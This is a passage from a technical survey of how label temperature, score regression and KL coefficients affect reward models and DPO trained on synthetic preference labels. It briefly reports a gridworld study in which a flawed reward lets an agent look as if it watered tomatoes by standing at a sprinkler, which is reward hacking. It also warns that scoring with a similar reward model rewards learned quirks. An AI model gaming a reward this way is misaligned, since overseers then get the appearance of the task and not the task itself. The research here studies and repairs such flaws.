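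Another experiment is much closer to a synthetic pipeline. A reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Whitfill and Slocum trained one 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the sign of each score gap, and another with difference regression on the gap itself. Training on the gap improved the mean reward about 50% more than DPO did, and the improvement was larger after 2,000 steps than DPO's was after 14,000. This is good evidence that hard labels discard useful information, but not that soft labels do, because they didn't try soft labels. They also measured success with a reward model of the same kind that had supplied the training signal, so learning any quirks in its scores would count as improvement.

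The results with the real payments are weaker. On held-out pairs, the policy trained on payments ranked the preferred response higher 51.6% of the time and the DPO policy 51.1%, barely better than guessing. With each pair weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs where the better response won mainly on style, at 66.7% to 55.6%, which fits the idea that payments shift training towards substance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% for difference regression and 3.8% for DPO.

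All of those figures are for a DPO coefficient of 0.1. At 0.01, difference regression ranked 65.0% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. At 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. Difference regression did at least as well as DPO each time, but the coefficient mattered more than the method.

### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same data

Reward models trained on scores were hard to compare with those trained on preferences because the two kinds had usually learned from different datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of annotation for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Human annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then said which response in each pair was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

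They tried several ways of using the strength of preference, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3. One was to subtract it inside the loss as a margin, much as Cui and colleagues had done. Another, which they introduced, was to multiply the loss by it:

$$\text{loss} = -m\,\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This has the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times. All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the test was RewardBench:

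| Training method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, loss scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the data format hardly matters as long as training uses the strength of preference. The 0.3-point gap between the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch is too small to favor either. Combining the two methods helped only when the second stage used preference strength. Following regression with ordinary Bradley-Terry training lowered the result from 93.0% to 92.7%.

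They also converted the individual ratings into preferences, as synthetic pipelines do. The resulting Bradley-Terry models were weaker, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the coarseness of the ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Regression on those scores would miss the same differences.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with 40 smaller base models, none much larger than 10 billion parameters. Regression beat Bradley-Terry training on 37 of them, and its average score across all 40 was 13 points higher. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, regression scored 83.2% and Bradley-Terry training scored 68.7%.

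Such a large difference probably comes more from training than from the information in the labels. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting, and several of the resulting models scored below 57%, where guessing would give about 50%. Their Bradley-Terry models learned only from the direction of each preference. The regression models predicted five attributes, and Ahrabian and colleagues tuned the weights for combining them on a validation set of preferences. They suggest that the advantage shrinks with stronger base models, which would explain the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, but it doesn't clearly shrink across the models they tested. The advantage was 16 points for Gemma 2 9B and 28 for Falcon3 10B.

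Both studies used human annotators. Score regression would be much less appealing if an AI judge's scores were less reliable than its choices between responses.

### Whether judge scores are measurements

Training on scores means adding them across prompts, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Suppose policy A scores 9 and 2 on two prompts, while policy B scores 7 and 5. B has the higher total, 12 to 11. Squaring the scores leaves the winner on each prompt unchanged but puts A ahead, 85 to 74. If a judge's scores only rank responses, the original totals are no more correct than the squared ones.

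Whitfill and Slocum chose money over ordinary rating scales because a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. Their experiments therefore lend only indirect support to regression on a judge's 1–10 scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises a similar objection to regression on the time people take to choose, because that regression has to assume an exact formula linking time to strength of preference.

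AI judges may also compare better than they score. Yu gave two Gemini models written descriptions of simulated moon landings and checked their judgments against the simulator's reward. The stronger judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, picked the better landing in 66.0% of pairs when it compared the two directly. When it scored each landing from 0 to 10, the scores put 55.3% of pairs in the right order, with ties counted as half. The weaker judge got 65.2% by comparing and 57.1% by scoring.

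Ties caused much of this shortfall. Flash gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs it scored were tied. Excluding the ties raises the accuracy of its scores to about 61%, still below direct comparison even though the remaining pairs were presumably easier. A pipeline that makes pairs from scores inherits the same errors, so this result favors asking the judge to compare directly over converting its scores into labels.

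The results of direct comparisons can also cluster. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train AI research agents, first had a judge mark each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half the reports received nearly full marks. It then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model, and the judge returned "lose" almost every time. Some judges also use most of the scale when scoring. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive judges are to the wording of a prompt, 13 of 25 judges used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four, though any of them may have used some points very rarely.

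Finer scores can help even when they are less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge's marks on a list of criteria as the reward. The judge either marked each criterion as met or unmet, or rated the response on it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, although many of the differences were small. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts. But ratings produced fewer tied rewards in every setting, and models trained this way learn nothing from responses whose rewards are tied.

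### The unit comes back

Using scores as rewards removes *T* from the pipeline, but someone still has to choose how much reward each point adds. Direct RLAIF rescales scores from 1 to 10 into −1 to 1, which divides every gap by 4.5. A two-point gap becomes a reward difference of 0.44, the same difference a reward model would ideally learn from soft labels at *T* = 4.5. Using the raw scores corresponds to *T* = 1. As with a change in *T*, the choice is harmless only if the KL coefficient λ changes to match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which uses a reasoning model as the judge, also includes a KL penalty in its objective and writes λ as β.

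Whitfill and Slocum also had to deal with this, so they rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as the values from a Bradley-Terry model, which made the regularization comparable for the two methods. Without such a step, recording the payments in cents would have made every target a hundred times as large. Reward models also differ in their units. Wang and colleagues' regression models give rewards that mostly stay between 0 and 4, like the ratings they learned from, while the rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

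Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that Zhang and colleagues used, appears to solve the problem. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. With that division, multiplying all the scores by ten changes nothing.

But the division happens separately for each prompt, so it also erases the differences between prompts that were the main reason for keeping the scores. A group scored 8, 8, 8 and 7 produces the same training signal as one scored 10, 10, 10 and 1. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, warns that when a judge can barely tell good responses apart, dividing by a tiny spread turns its random errors into large updates. In Yu's example of the option that usually earns 1 and occasionally −20, GRPO was trained on the actual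 rewards and still settled on the option with the lower average in all 20 runs. Only the version without the division settled on the option with the higher average.

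## How much a label tells at each temperature

A reward model trained on pairs receives only the labels, so training has to recover the judge's scores from them. At a very low temperature, a one-point gap between scores produces the same labels as a six-point gap, so collecting more labels can't distinguish them. At a very high temperature, the labels are essentially random for both gaps. A sampled label carries the most information about the size of a gap at an intermediate temperature, which a short calculation can find.

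### The size of a gap

Call the gap *s*, and let *p* = σ(*s*/*T*) be the chance that the label favors the first response. Fisher information measures how precisely a piece of data pins down an unknown number. If each label has information *I* about the gap, the best estimate from *n* labels has a standard error of about 1/√(*nI*). For an outcome that is either 1 or 0, the formula is

$$I = \frac{(\text{change in } p \text{ per point of gap})^2}{\text{variance of the label}}$$

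The logistic curve changes by *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* per point, and the label's variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$I = \frac{\big[p(1-p)/T\big]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same formula for human raters with limited attention, writing β for what is here 1/*T*.

For a gap of one point, the formula gives the third column below. The fourth column is the number of labels needed for a standard error of a tenth of a point. The last column is the number needed for a majority vote to identify the higher-scored response at least 95% of the time.

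| *T* | Labels that follow the score | Information per label | Labels to measure the gap | Labels to find the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 | 11 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.015 | 6,500 | about 175 |

A label carries little information about the size of the score gap when the temperature is very low or very high. At *T* = 0.1, the lower-scored response in a pair with a one-point gap gets about one label in 22,000. Such a gap can be distinguished from a wider one only by how often these reversals occur, and a dataset of ordinary size may contain none. At *T* = 4, reversals are common, but their frequency barely depends on the gap. Widening the gap from 1 to 1.1 raises the share of labels that follow the score from 56.2% to 56.8%. At *T* = 0.42, the same change raises it from 91.5% to 93.2%, which is much easier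 to detect.

To find the best temperature for a given gap, write *u* for *s*/*T*. The information becomes

$$I = \frac{u^2\,\sigma(u)\,[1-\sigma(u)]}{s^2}$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives *u* tanh(*u*/2) = 2, which has the solution *u* ≈ 2.4. The label then follows the higher score about 92% of the time. The best *T* for measuring a gap is therefore the gap divided by 2.4, or 0.42 for one point and 1.7 for four.

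A dataset contains many gaps, so any single *T* suits some better than others. The next table gives the information in a label as a percentage of the most that a label could carry about that gap:

| Gap | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 45% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 45% | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 64% | 96% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 20% | 93% | 90% |

JudgeArena's default temperature of 3.3 points is ideal for measuring an eight-point gap. At that temperature, a label on a one-point gap carries a twentieth of the information it would at the ideal temperature for that gap.

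When data is limited, *T* is more than a unit of measurement, because it affects how accurately a reward model learns the ratios between score gaps. With unlimited data, the model would learn the same ratios at any positive *T*. Suppose we sample 1,000 labels for pairs two points apart and 1,000 for pairs four points apart, then use them to estimate the ratio of the second gap to the first. The standard error of that ratio is about 8% at *T* = 1, 9% at *T* = 2, 13% at *T* = 3.3 and 36% at *T* = 10. At *T* = 0.5, there is a 72% chance that none of the four-point pairs gets a reversed label, which would make the estimate infinite.

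### The order of two responses

The last column of the first table has no peak. A lower temperature is always better for someone who wants to know only which response the judge scored higher.

Xing quantifies this by asking how well one label distinguishes a gap of *s* from a gap of −*s*. The KL divergence between the two label distributions is

$$D = \frac{s}{T}\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{2T}\right)$$

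and it grows without limit as *T* falls. For a one-point gap, it is 0.03 at *T* = 4, 0.46 at *T* = 1 and 10 at *T* = 0.1. Any method that gets the order wrong with probability at most α needs at least 2(1 − 2α)²/*D* labels. With α = 5% and *T* = 4, the minimum is 53, so the 175 that a majority vote takes is about three times the theoretical floor.

At high temperatures, *D* is close to *s*²/(2*T*²), so doubling *T* roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to determine a pair's order. Information about the gap's size also falls with the square of *T*, so a very high temperature wastes labels on both tasks. The tasks conflict only below the temperature at which information about the gap peaks. For a pair whose scores differ by one point, lowering *T* from 0.42 to 0.1 makes the order almost certain after a single label, but measuring the gap then takes about a hundred times as many labels.

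### Random labels and informative labels

At an infinite temperature, every label is a fair coin flip and contains no information about the scores. Its entropy, the information-theoretic measure of unpredictability, is still one bit, the most a two-way outcome can have. High entropy therefore doesn't by itself make a label informative about the scores, although people often describe close calls as the most informative comparisons because a 50–50 label is the hardest to predict.

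The puzzle disappears once the entropy is split by its source. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2. By symmetry, each response gets the label half the time, so the label has one bit of entropy at every temperature. Some of that unpredictability comes from not knowing the gap, and the rest comes from the random draw:

| *T* | Entropy of the label | From the gap | From the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
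| Near 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The third column is the mutual information between the gap and the label, the amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Xing proves that at high temperatures it shrinks with the square of *T*. For raters without a built-in bias towards either response, it is approximately

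$$\frac{\text{variance of the gap}}{8\,T^2}$$

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits.

The usual advice about close calls still holds when *T* is fixed. The Fisher information *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*² is then largest where *p* is 0.5, so a label on a near-tie gives a more precise estimate of the gap in points than a label on a lopsided pair. The advice fails when a high temperature produces the even split. Suppose 100 labels on one pair split 50–50. At *T* = 0.5, a 95% confidence interval for the gap is about ±0.2 points, so the responses are nearly tied. At *T* = 10, the interval is about ±3.9 points, which is compatible with scores of 8 and 5.

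Xing says the first kind of comparison is hard because the options are close, and the second is hard because the difference between them is hidden. The distinction matters most for human raters, who may miss a subtle but dangerous flaw and then choose more or less at random. The labels alone can't show which of these reasons made a comparison hard.

More labels can compensate for a high temperature, but only slowly. Xing gives a general limit. Suppose the true reward function is one of *M* equally likely candidates, and let *d* be the largest KL divergence between the labels that two candidates predict for the same pair. After *n* labels, any method of choosing among the candidates is wrong with probability at least

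$$1 - \frac{n\,d + \log 2}{\log M}$$

even if it can decide which pair to label next as it goes along. With 1,024 candidates whose gaps all lie between −1 and 1, being right half the time takes at least 6 labels at *T* = 1 and at least 555 at *T* = 10. These are lower bounds, and real training needs far more. They do show why a count of labels is a poor measure of a dataset's value unless the temperature comes with it.

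### Choosing pairs instead of a temperature

Statisticians who plan comparison experiments usually can't change the noise, so they choose which items to compare. Each comparison has what they call an expected choice probability, and a good design aims for useful probabilities.

Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, work in units where *T* is 1, so the information in one comparison is *p*(1 − *p*). They look for D-optimal designs, which minimize the joint uncertainty about all the items' values. Ranking *m* items on a common scale takes at least *m* − 1 different comparisons. They prove that if a design with exactly *m* − 1 comparisons is optimal, it links the items in a chain, with each item compared only to its neighbors.

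By their condition, the chain is optimal for three responses with evenly spaced scores when neighboring scores are at least 1.06 *T* apart, which corresponds to a label probability of 74%. With scores of 9, 7 and 5 at *T* = 1, the best plan compares 9 with 7 and 7 with 5, but never 9 with 5, because that label would carry only about a sixth as much information as either of the others. At *T* = 3.3, the scores are too close together relative to the noise, and some direct comparisons of 9 with 5 would help.

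Many pipelines pair the best response with the worst. This makes the label very likely to follow the judge's ordering, but it is an inefficient way to measure how much better one response is. Sun and colleagues conclude from a theorem that comparisons should involve responses with fairly similar rewards. Their bound on the error in a learned reward gap equals the error in the predicted probability divided by roughly *p*(1 − *p*), so it becomes very loose when one response is strongly favored. For example, moving a prediction from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, whereas moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70.

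The best design depends on the values the experiment is meant to estimate, which is awkward when the raters are people. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid this problem by replacing the logistic model with a linear approximation, so every comparison has the same noise and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) drops out. Their method can select from more than 100 million possible pairs in under an hour, but it treats a comparison with a near-certain outcome as equally informative as a close one if the items' features differ to the same degree. A synthetic pipeline doesn't need this shortcut, because the judge's scores give *p* before anyone draws a label.

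The 92% figure also applies when the unknown is *T* itself, as it is for someone fitting the slope to human votes. One vote gives *s*²*p*(1 − *p*) of information about the slope, which is largest when the gap is 2.4 times *T*. If human agreement corresponds to a *T* of about 2 points, as it did for several of the judges that Kargi and Salinas tested, the most useful votes are on pairs with a gap of nearly five points. Near-ties give almost no information about the slope, since people split evenly on them whatever it is. A designer should still collect votes at other gaps, because votes at a single gap aren't enough to check whether the curve has the right shape.

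### Noise that makes size recoverable

Adding noise to a label can make it more informative. Engineers use the same effect in one-bit measurement. A comparator shows only whether a voltage is above zero, so it gives the same reading for 0.1 volts and 5 volts. If an engineer adds random noise of a known size, called dither, before each reading, the share of positive readings rises with the voltage, and averaging many readings recovers the voltage.

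When the label temperature *T* is above zero, the share of labels that favor the higher-scored response can reveal the size of the score gap. With 10,000 labels on pairs with a one-point gap and 10,000 on pairs with a four-point gap, the higher-scored response gets every label in both sets at *T* = 0. At *T* = 1, it gets about 7,311 in the first set and 9,820 in the second. Multiplying *T* by the log-odds of those shares recovers the gaps of 1 and 4.

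Dither is useful because a comparator outputs only whether the voltage is above a threshold, not the voltage itself. The synthetic pipeline computes the score gap before it draws a label, so it can pass the probability to the reward model directly instead of adding noise and relying on the reward model to average it out.

### What sampling costs

Sampling labels leaves the expected loss unchanged but adds noise to the gradient. With a soft label *q*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward model's margin *z* is σ(*z*) − *q*. With a sampled label, it is σ(*z*) − *y*, where *y* is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. The mean gradient is the same, but sampling raises its variance from zero to *q*(1 − *q*).

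For scores of 8 and 6 at a slope of 0.3, *q* is 0.65. If a reward model starts with a margin of zero, the soft label gives it a gradient of −0.15, which modestly widens the margin in the right direction. The sampled label gives −0.5 in 65% of cases and +0.5 in 35%. The standard deviation of the sampled gradient is 0.48, more than three times the size of the soft-label gradient, so the pipeline would have to average about 11 such labels to make the two roughly equal. At *T* = 1, the soft-label gradient is −0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so sampling adds less noise relative to the signal.

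A soft label gives the exact gap to anyone who knows *T*, whereas recovering it exactly from sampled labels would take infinitely many of them. The peak at 92% therefore applies only to sampled labels. Soft labels lose information only through rounding. If a pipeline stores them to two decimal places, every gap wider than about 5.3 *T* becomes a label of 1.

The pipeline also draws each sampled label only once. If training passes over the dataset several times, a large enough network can memorize the reversed labels. Drawing fresh labels on every pass would prevent this, as would averaging several draws per pair, which divides the variance by the number of draws. Both methods approximate the soft label indirectly.

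Liu and colleagues found that exact probabilities beat sampled labels by about five percentage points on RewardBench, which suggests that the added variance matters in practice. Sampling from a known score is still reasonable when the training code accepts only "chosen" and "rejected", or when researchers want to imitate human raters, whose votes arrive one at a time.

### Experiments with noisier labels

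Most experiments that vary label noise are meant to imitate human raters. They follow the design used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels, use it to select responses or to train a model that writes them, and score the resulting responses with the gold model.

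Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for validation. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so *T* was zero. In a footnote, they say they also tried sampling the labels and "observed noisier results", but they give no figures. Hard labels left the smaller models miscalibrated, so after the experiments the researchers rescaled those models' outputs to fit soft labels from the gold model. This amounts to choosing a temperature after training. The rescaling could not affect the experiments in which a model picked the best of several responses.

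Even without label noise, their reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The counts in the first table are much smaller because they assume repeated labels on a single gap, whereas a reward model has to learn which features of a text the gold model scores highly. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

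#### A gridworld at two temperatures

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, raised *T* directly. Their method learns from preferences how to correct a flawed, human-written reward function. In the test that varied *T*, an agent moves around a small grid watering tomatoes. The flawed reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. The simulated rater compares whole runs of the agent by their true reward.

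Raising *T* from 1 to 1.1 left the agent's performance unchanged, and raising it to 2 made performance worse. Doubling *T* halves the log-odds, so a rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at *T* = 1 does so 75% of the time at *T* = 2. By the formulas above, a label on such a pair loses about half its information about the size of the gap and more than two-thirds about the order. At *T* = 1.1, accuracy falls only to 88%, so the lack of effect is unsurprising. The test changed only *T*, but it covers one toy environment, and the method depends on an unusual loss function that favors lowering rewards over raising them.

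#### Six temperatures and 40,000 labels

Sun and colleagues ran the widest sweep. They sampled 40,000 labels at slopes of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5 and 10, which correspond to temperatures from 2 down to 0.1. The share of labels that contradicted the gold model fell from 38% at *T* = 2 to 5% at *T* = 0.1. Six language models wrote the responses to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each combination of model and dataset, only *T* changed.

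They compared two kinds of reward model. One used the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other was an ordinary classifier that predicted whether a response had won from that response alone. Both worked from numerical summaries of the text instead of retraining a whole language model, which made thousands of runs practical. To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt and measured the improvement in gold score.

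More label errors led both the classifiers and the Bradley-Terry models to pick worse responses, but the classifiers' performance dropped less. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So a comparison of the two training methods at one temperature may not hold at another. The sweep can't show whether a very low temperature hurts the measurement of gaps between responses, because picking the best response depends only on their order.

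The error rate depends on both *T* and the gaps between scores. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to *T*, about 67.5% of labels favor the response with the higher score. If the standard deviation is twice *T*, about 78% do. Sun and colleagues report similar accuracies in terms of the standard deviation of individual scores, but their numbers fit the standard deviation of the gaps. For two independent responses, the gaps' standard deviation is 1.4 times as large as that of individual scores, so when *T* equals the standard deviation of individual scores, the accuracy is about 73%.

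An engineer can therefore get cleaner labels by widening the score gaps instead of lowering *T*. Sun and colleagues did this by comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in gold score. At *T* = 1, reward models trained on these pairs beat those trained on the usual same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs came from the middle of a ranking of ten responses, where the gaps are small. Training on those pairs alone often failed to produce a useful reward model. Cross-prompt comparisons added little when the same-prompt pairs matched the best of the ten with the worst. Responses to different prompts also differ in content, and a judge's scores may not be comparable from one prompt to another, so the experiment changes more than the noise.

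#### One label in three reversed

The largest test compares two temperatures. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons used to train it. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, once on hard labels and once on labels sampled at *T* = 1, with the same starting weights, pair order and test responses. Sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels.

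The theory predicts that the best achievable gold score grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Results with both hard and sampled labels followed this pattern. For the smaller model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the gold score with hard labels and 95.1% with sampled labels. For the larger model, it explained 98.9% and 96.3%. A plain logarithm fit the smaller model's results with sampled labels equally well, so these noisy data support slow growth but don't determine its exact form.

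According to the theory, a reward model can remain useful despite so many reversals because the noise averages out over many comparisons. The proof assumes that every response in a set is compared with every other one and scored by the share of comparisons it wins. Each label is unreliable, but a response in a set of 500 takes part in 499 comparisons, and the noise in its win rate shrinks as the set grows. With enough comparisons, choosing the response with the highest win rate works almost as well as choosing by the true order. Aouad and colleagues suspect that their noisy runs fit the formula less tightly because they had too few comparisons for the noise to average out fully.

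The noise could have lowered every point on the curve without worsening the fit, because the percentages describe only the curve's shape. The theory allows for this, since the guaranteed gain includes a multiplier that depends on *T* relative to the spread of the gold scores. If the gaps were roughly normal, a reversal rate of 33.6% implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 *T*, so most pairs had gaps well below the 2.4 *T* at which a sampled label is most informative about gap size.

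## Whether the label scale changes the trained policy

Doubling *T* halves the reward gaps that a perfectly trained reward model learns, so the policy stays closer to its reference model if the KL penalty coefficient λ is unchanged. In theory, halving λ exactly cancels this effect. In practice, the correction often fails because other parts of training also depend on the size of the reward.

### The exact case

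For a single prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the reward of response *y*, and define a policy that reweights the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the training objective of any policy π in terms of this one:

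$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

A reward model trained on labels with temperature *T* learns *s*/*T* plus a constant, where *s* is the judge score. The constant cancels in *Z*, which leaves

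$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,s(y)/(\lambda T)}$$

Only the product λ*T* matters. It is the effective KL coefficient, measured in points on the judge's scale. Suppose the judge scores two responses 8 and 7, and the reference model is equally likely to write either:

| *T* | Effective coefficient at λ = 0.5 | Trained odds at λ = 0.5 | λ that keeps the odds at 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
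| 0.5 | 0.25 points | 54.6 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 7.4 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 point | 2.7 to 1 | 0.25 |

Changing *T* changes the trained policy unless the engineer also changes λ in proportion to 1/*T*. This correction works even if the network can't represent π\*, because dividing both the scores and λ by *T* divides the whole objective by *T*, so the same policy still does best.

The label temperature *T* can change which response the trained policy is more likely to write. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one by exp(score gap/(λ*T*)). Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write a response scored 6 as one scored 8. At λ = 0.5 and *T* = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 54.6, which makes it 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. At *T* = 2, training multiplies those odds by only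 7.4, so the worse response is still 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

### The DPO version

DPO puts β·*m*, the scaled log-probability ratio, in place of the reward. With soft labels, unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, β times the margin between two responses equals the log-odds of the label:

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_2) = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_1 - m_2 = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\beta T}$$

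The effective KL coefficient is β*T*. At β = 0.1, it is 0.1 points for labels made at *T* = 1 and 0.33 points for labels made with JudgeArena's slope of 0.3. If two responses score 8 and 6, DPO's target policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-scored response over the lower-scored one by e²⁰, or about 485 million, with the *T* = 1 labels and by e⁶, or about 403, with the JudgeArena labels. Factors this large are less surprising given that they apply to the probabilities of whole responses, which are products of hundreds of word probabilities.

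Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the same relation starting from human annotators. If λ is the KL coefficient for the true reward and the annotators' noise has scale *s*ₐ, the coefficient in the DPO loss is

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{s_a}$$

For synthetic labels, the true reward is the judge score and *s*ₐ is *T*, so λ = β*T*. The likelihood identifies only the ratio of the KL coefficient to the noise scale, so a coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 fits any set of labels as well as a coefficient of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. Sweeping β over human labels therefore can't separate a weak KL penalty from noisy annotators. A synthetic pipeline doesn't have this problem if *T* is recorded.

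The usual notation leaves out the noise scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that β is both the weight of the KL penalty in the KL-regularized objective and the multiplier on the margin in the DPO objective, because DPO inherits it from the formula for π\*. But these two coefficients are equal only if the noise scale is 1. It is safer to think of the DPO coefficient as the factor that converts log-probability ratios into units of reward, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does.

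Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective only if the optimal policy prefers the winning response, which it doesn't in the *T* = 2 example above. The derivation doesn't seem to need that condition. With soft labels and a flexible policy, both methods arrive at the same odds, whichever response those odds favor. The condition matters more with hard labels, because DPO then keeps raising the winner's odds, whereas reinforcement learning on a fixed reward stops at the trade-off set by λ.

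A less flexible policy causes a more serious problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy can't represent the true reward, DPO fits the closest reward the policy can represent. Which reward is closest depends on the label probabilities and on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make the best response more likely without making the second best less likely. When nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward.

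The same example shows that converting β doesn't always compensate for a change in *T*. Suppose each pair appears equally often and β is always set to 1/*T*, so the effective coefficient stays at 1. Minimizing the DPO loss then gives the best response a probability of 0.50 at *T* = 4, 0.48 at *T* = 1 and 0.40 at *T* = 0.25. At low temperatures all three labels are close to 0 or 1, so the loss no longer reflects that one gap is twice as wide as the others. Reinforcement learning on exact scores would give the same policy at all three temperatures, even with this limited network.

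### When no finite reward fits the labels

With hard labels, *T* is zero, so λ*T* and β*T* are also zero, and the loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Labels are called separable if some reward function ranks every training pair correctly. Scaling up that function then lowers the loss on every pair, so the total loss has no minimum.

Hard labels from a single set of judge scores never contradict each other, because they all follow the ordering of those scores. Any network that can reproduce this ordering can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its rewards. Human votes often contradict each other, which limits how large the rewards grow.

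*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) shows that if one response always beats another, the fitted reward gap goes to infinity, and the formula for π\* then gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the KL coefficient is. How far the policy moves then depends on when training stops. At λ = 0.5, a reward gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 22,000, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 485 million.

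Azar and colleagues add that the same thing can happen when the true preference is moderate but the dataset is small. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three votes will all favor it 51% of the time, and nothing in those votes keeps a fitted model's predicted preference at 80%. Sampled synthetic labels can cause the same problem if the network memorizes a single draw per pair. Soft labels avoid it because their optimum is finite at any positive temperature, and clamped labels avoid it too.

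According to Azar and colleagues, this affects reinforcement learning less in practice because reward models are usually underfitted, which keeps their rewards moderate. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument and says that DPO may produce a policy that always gives the same response.

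#### IPO's bounded target

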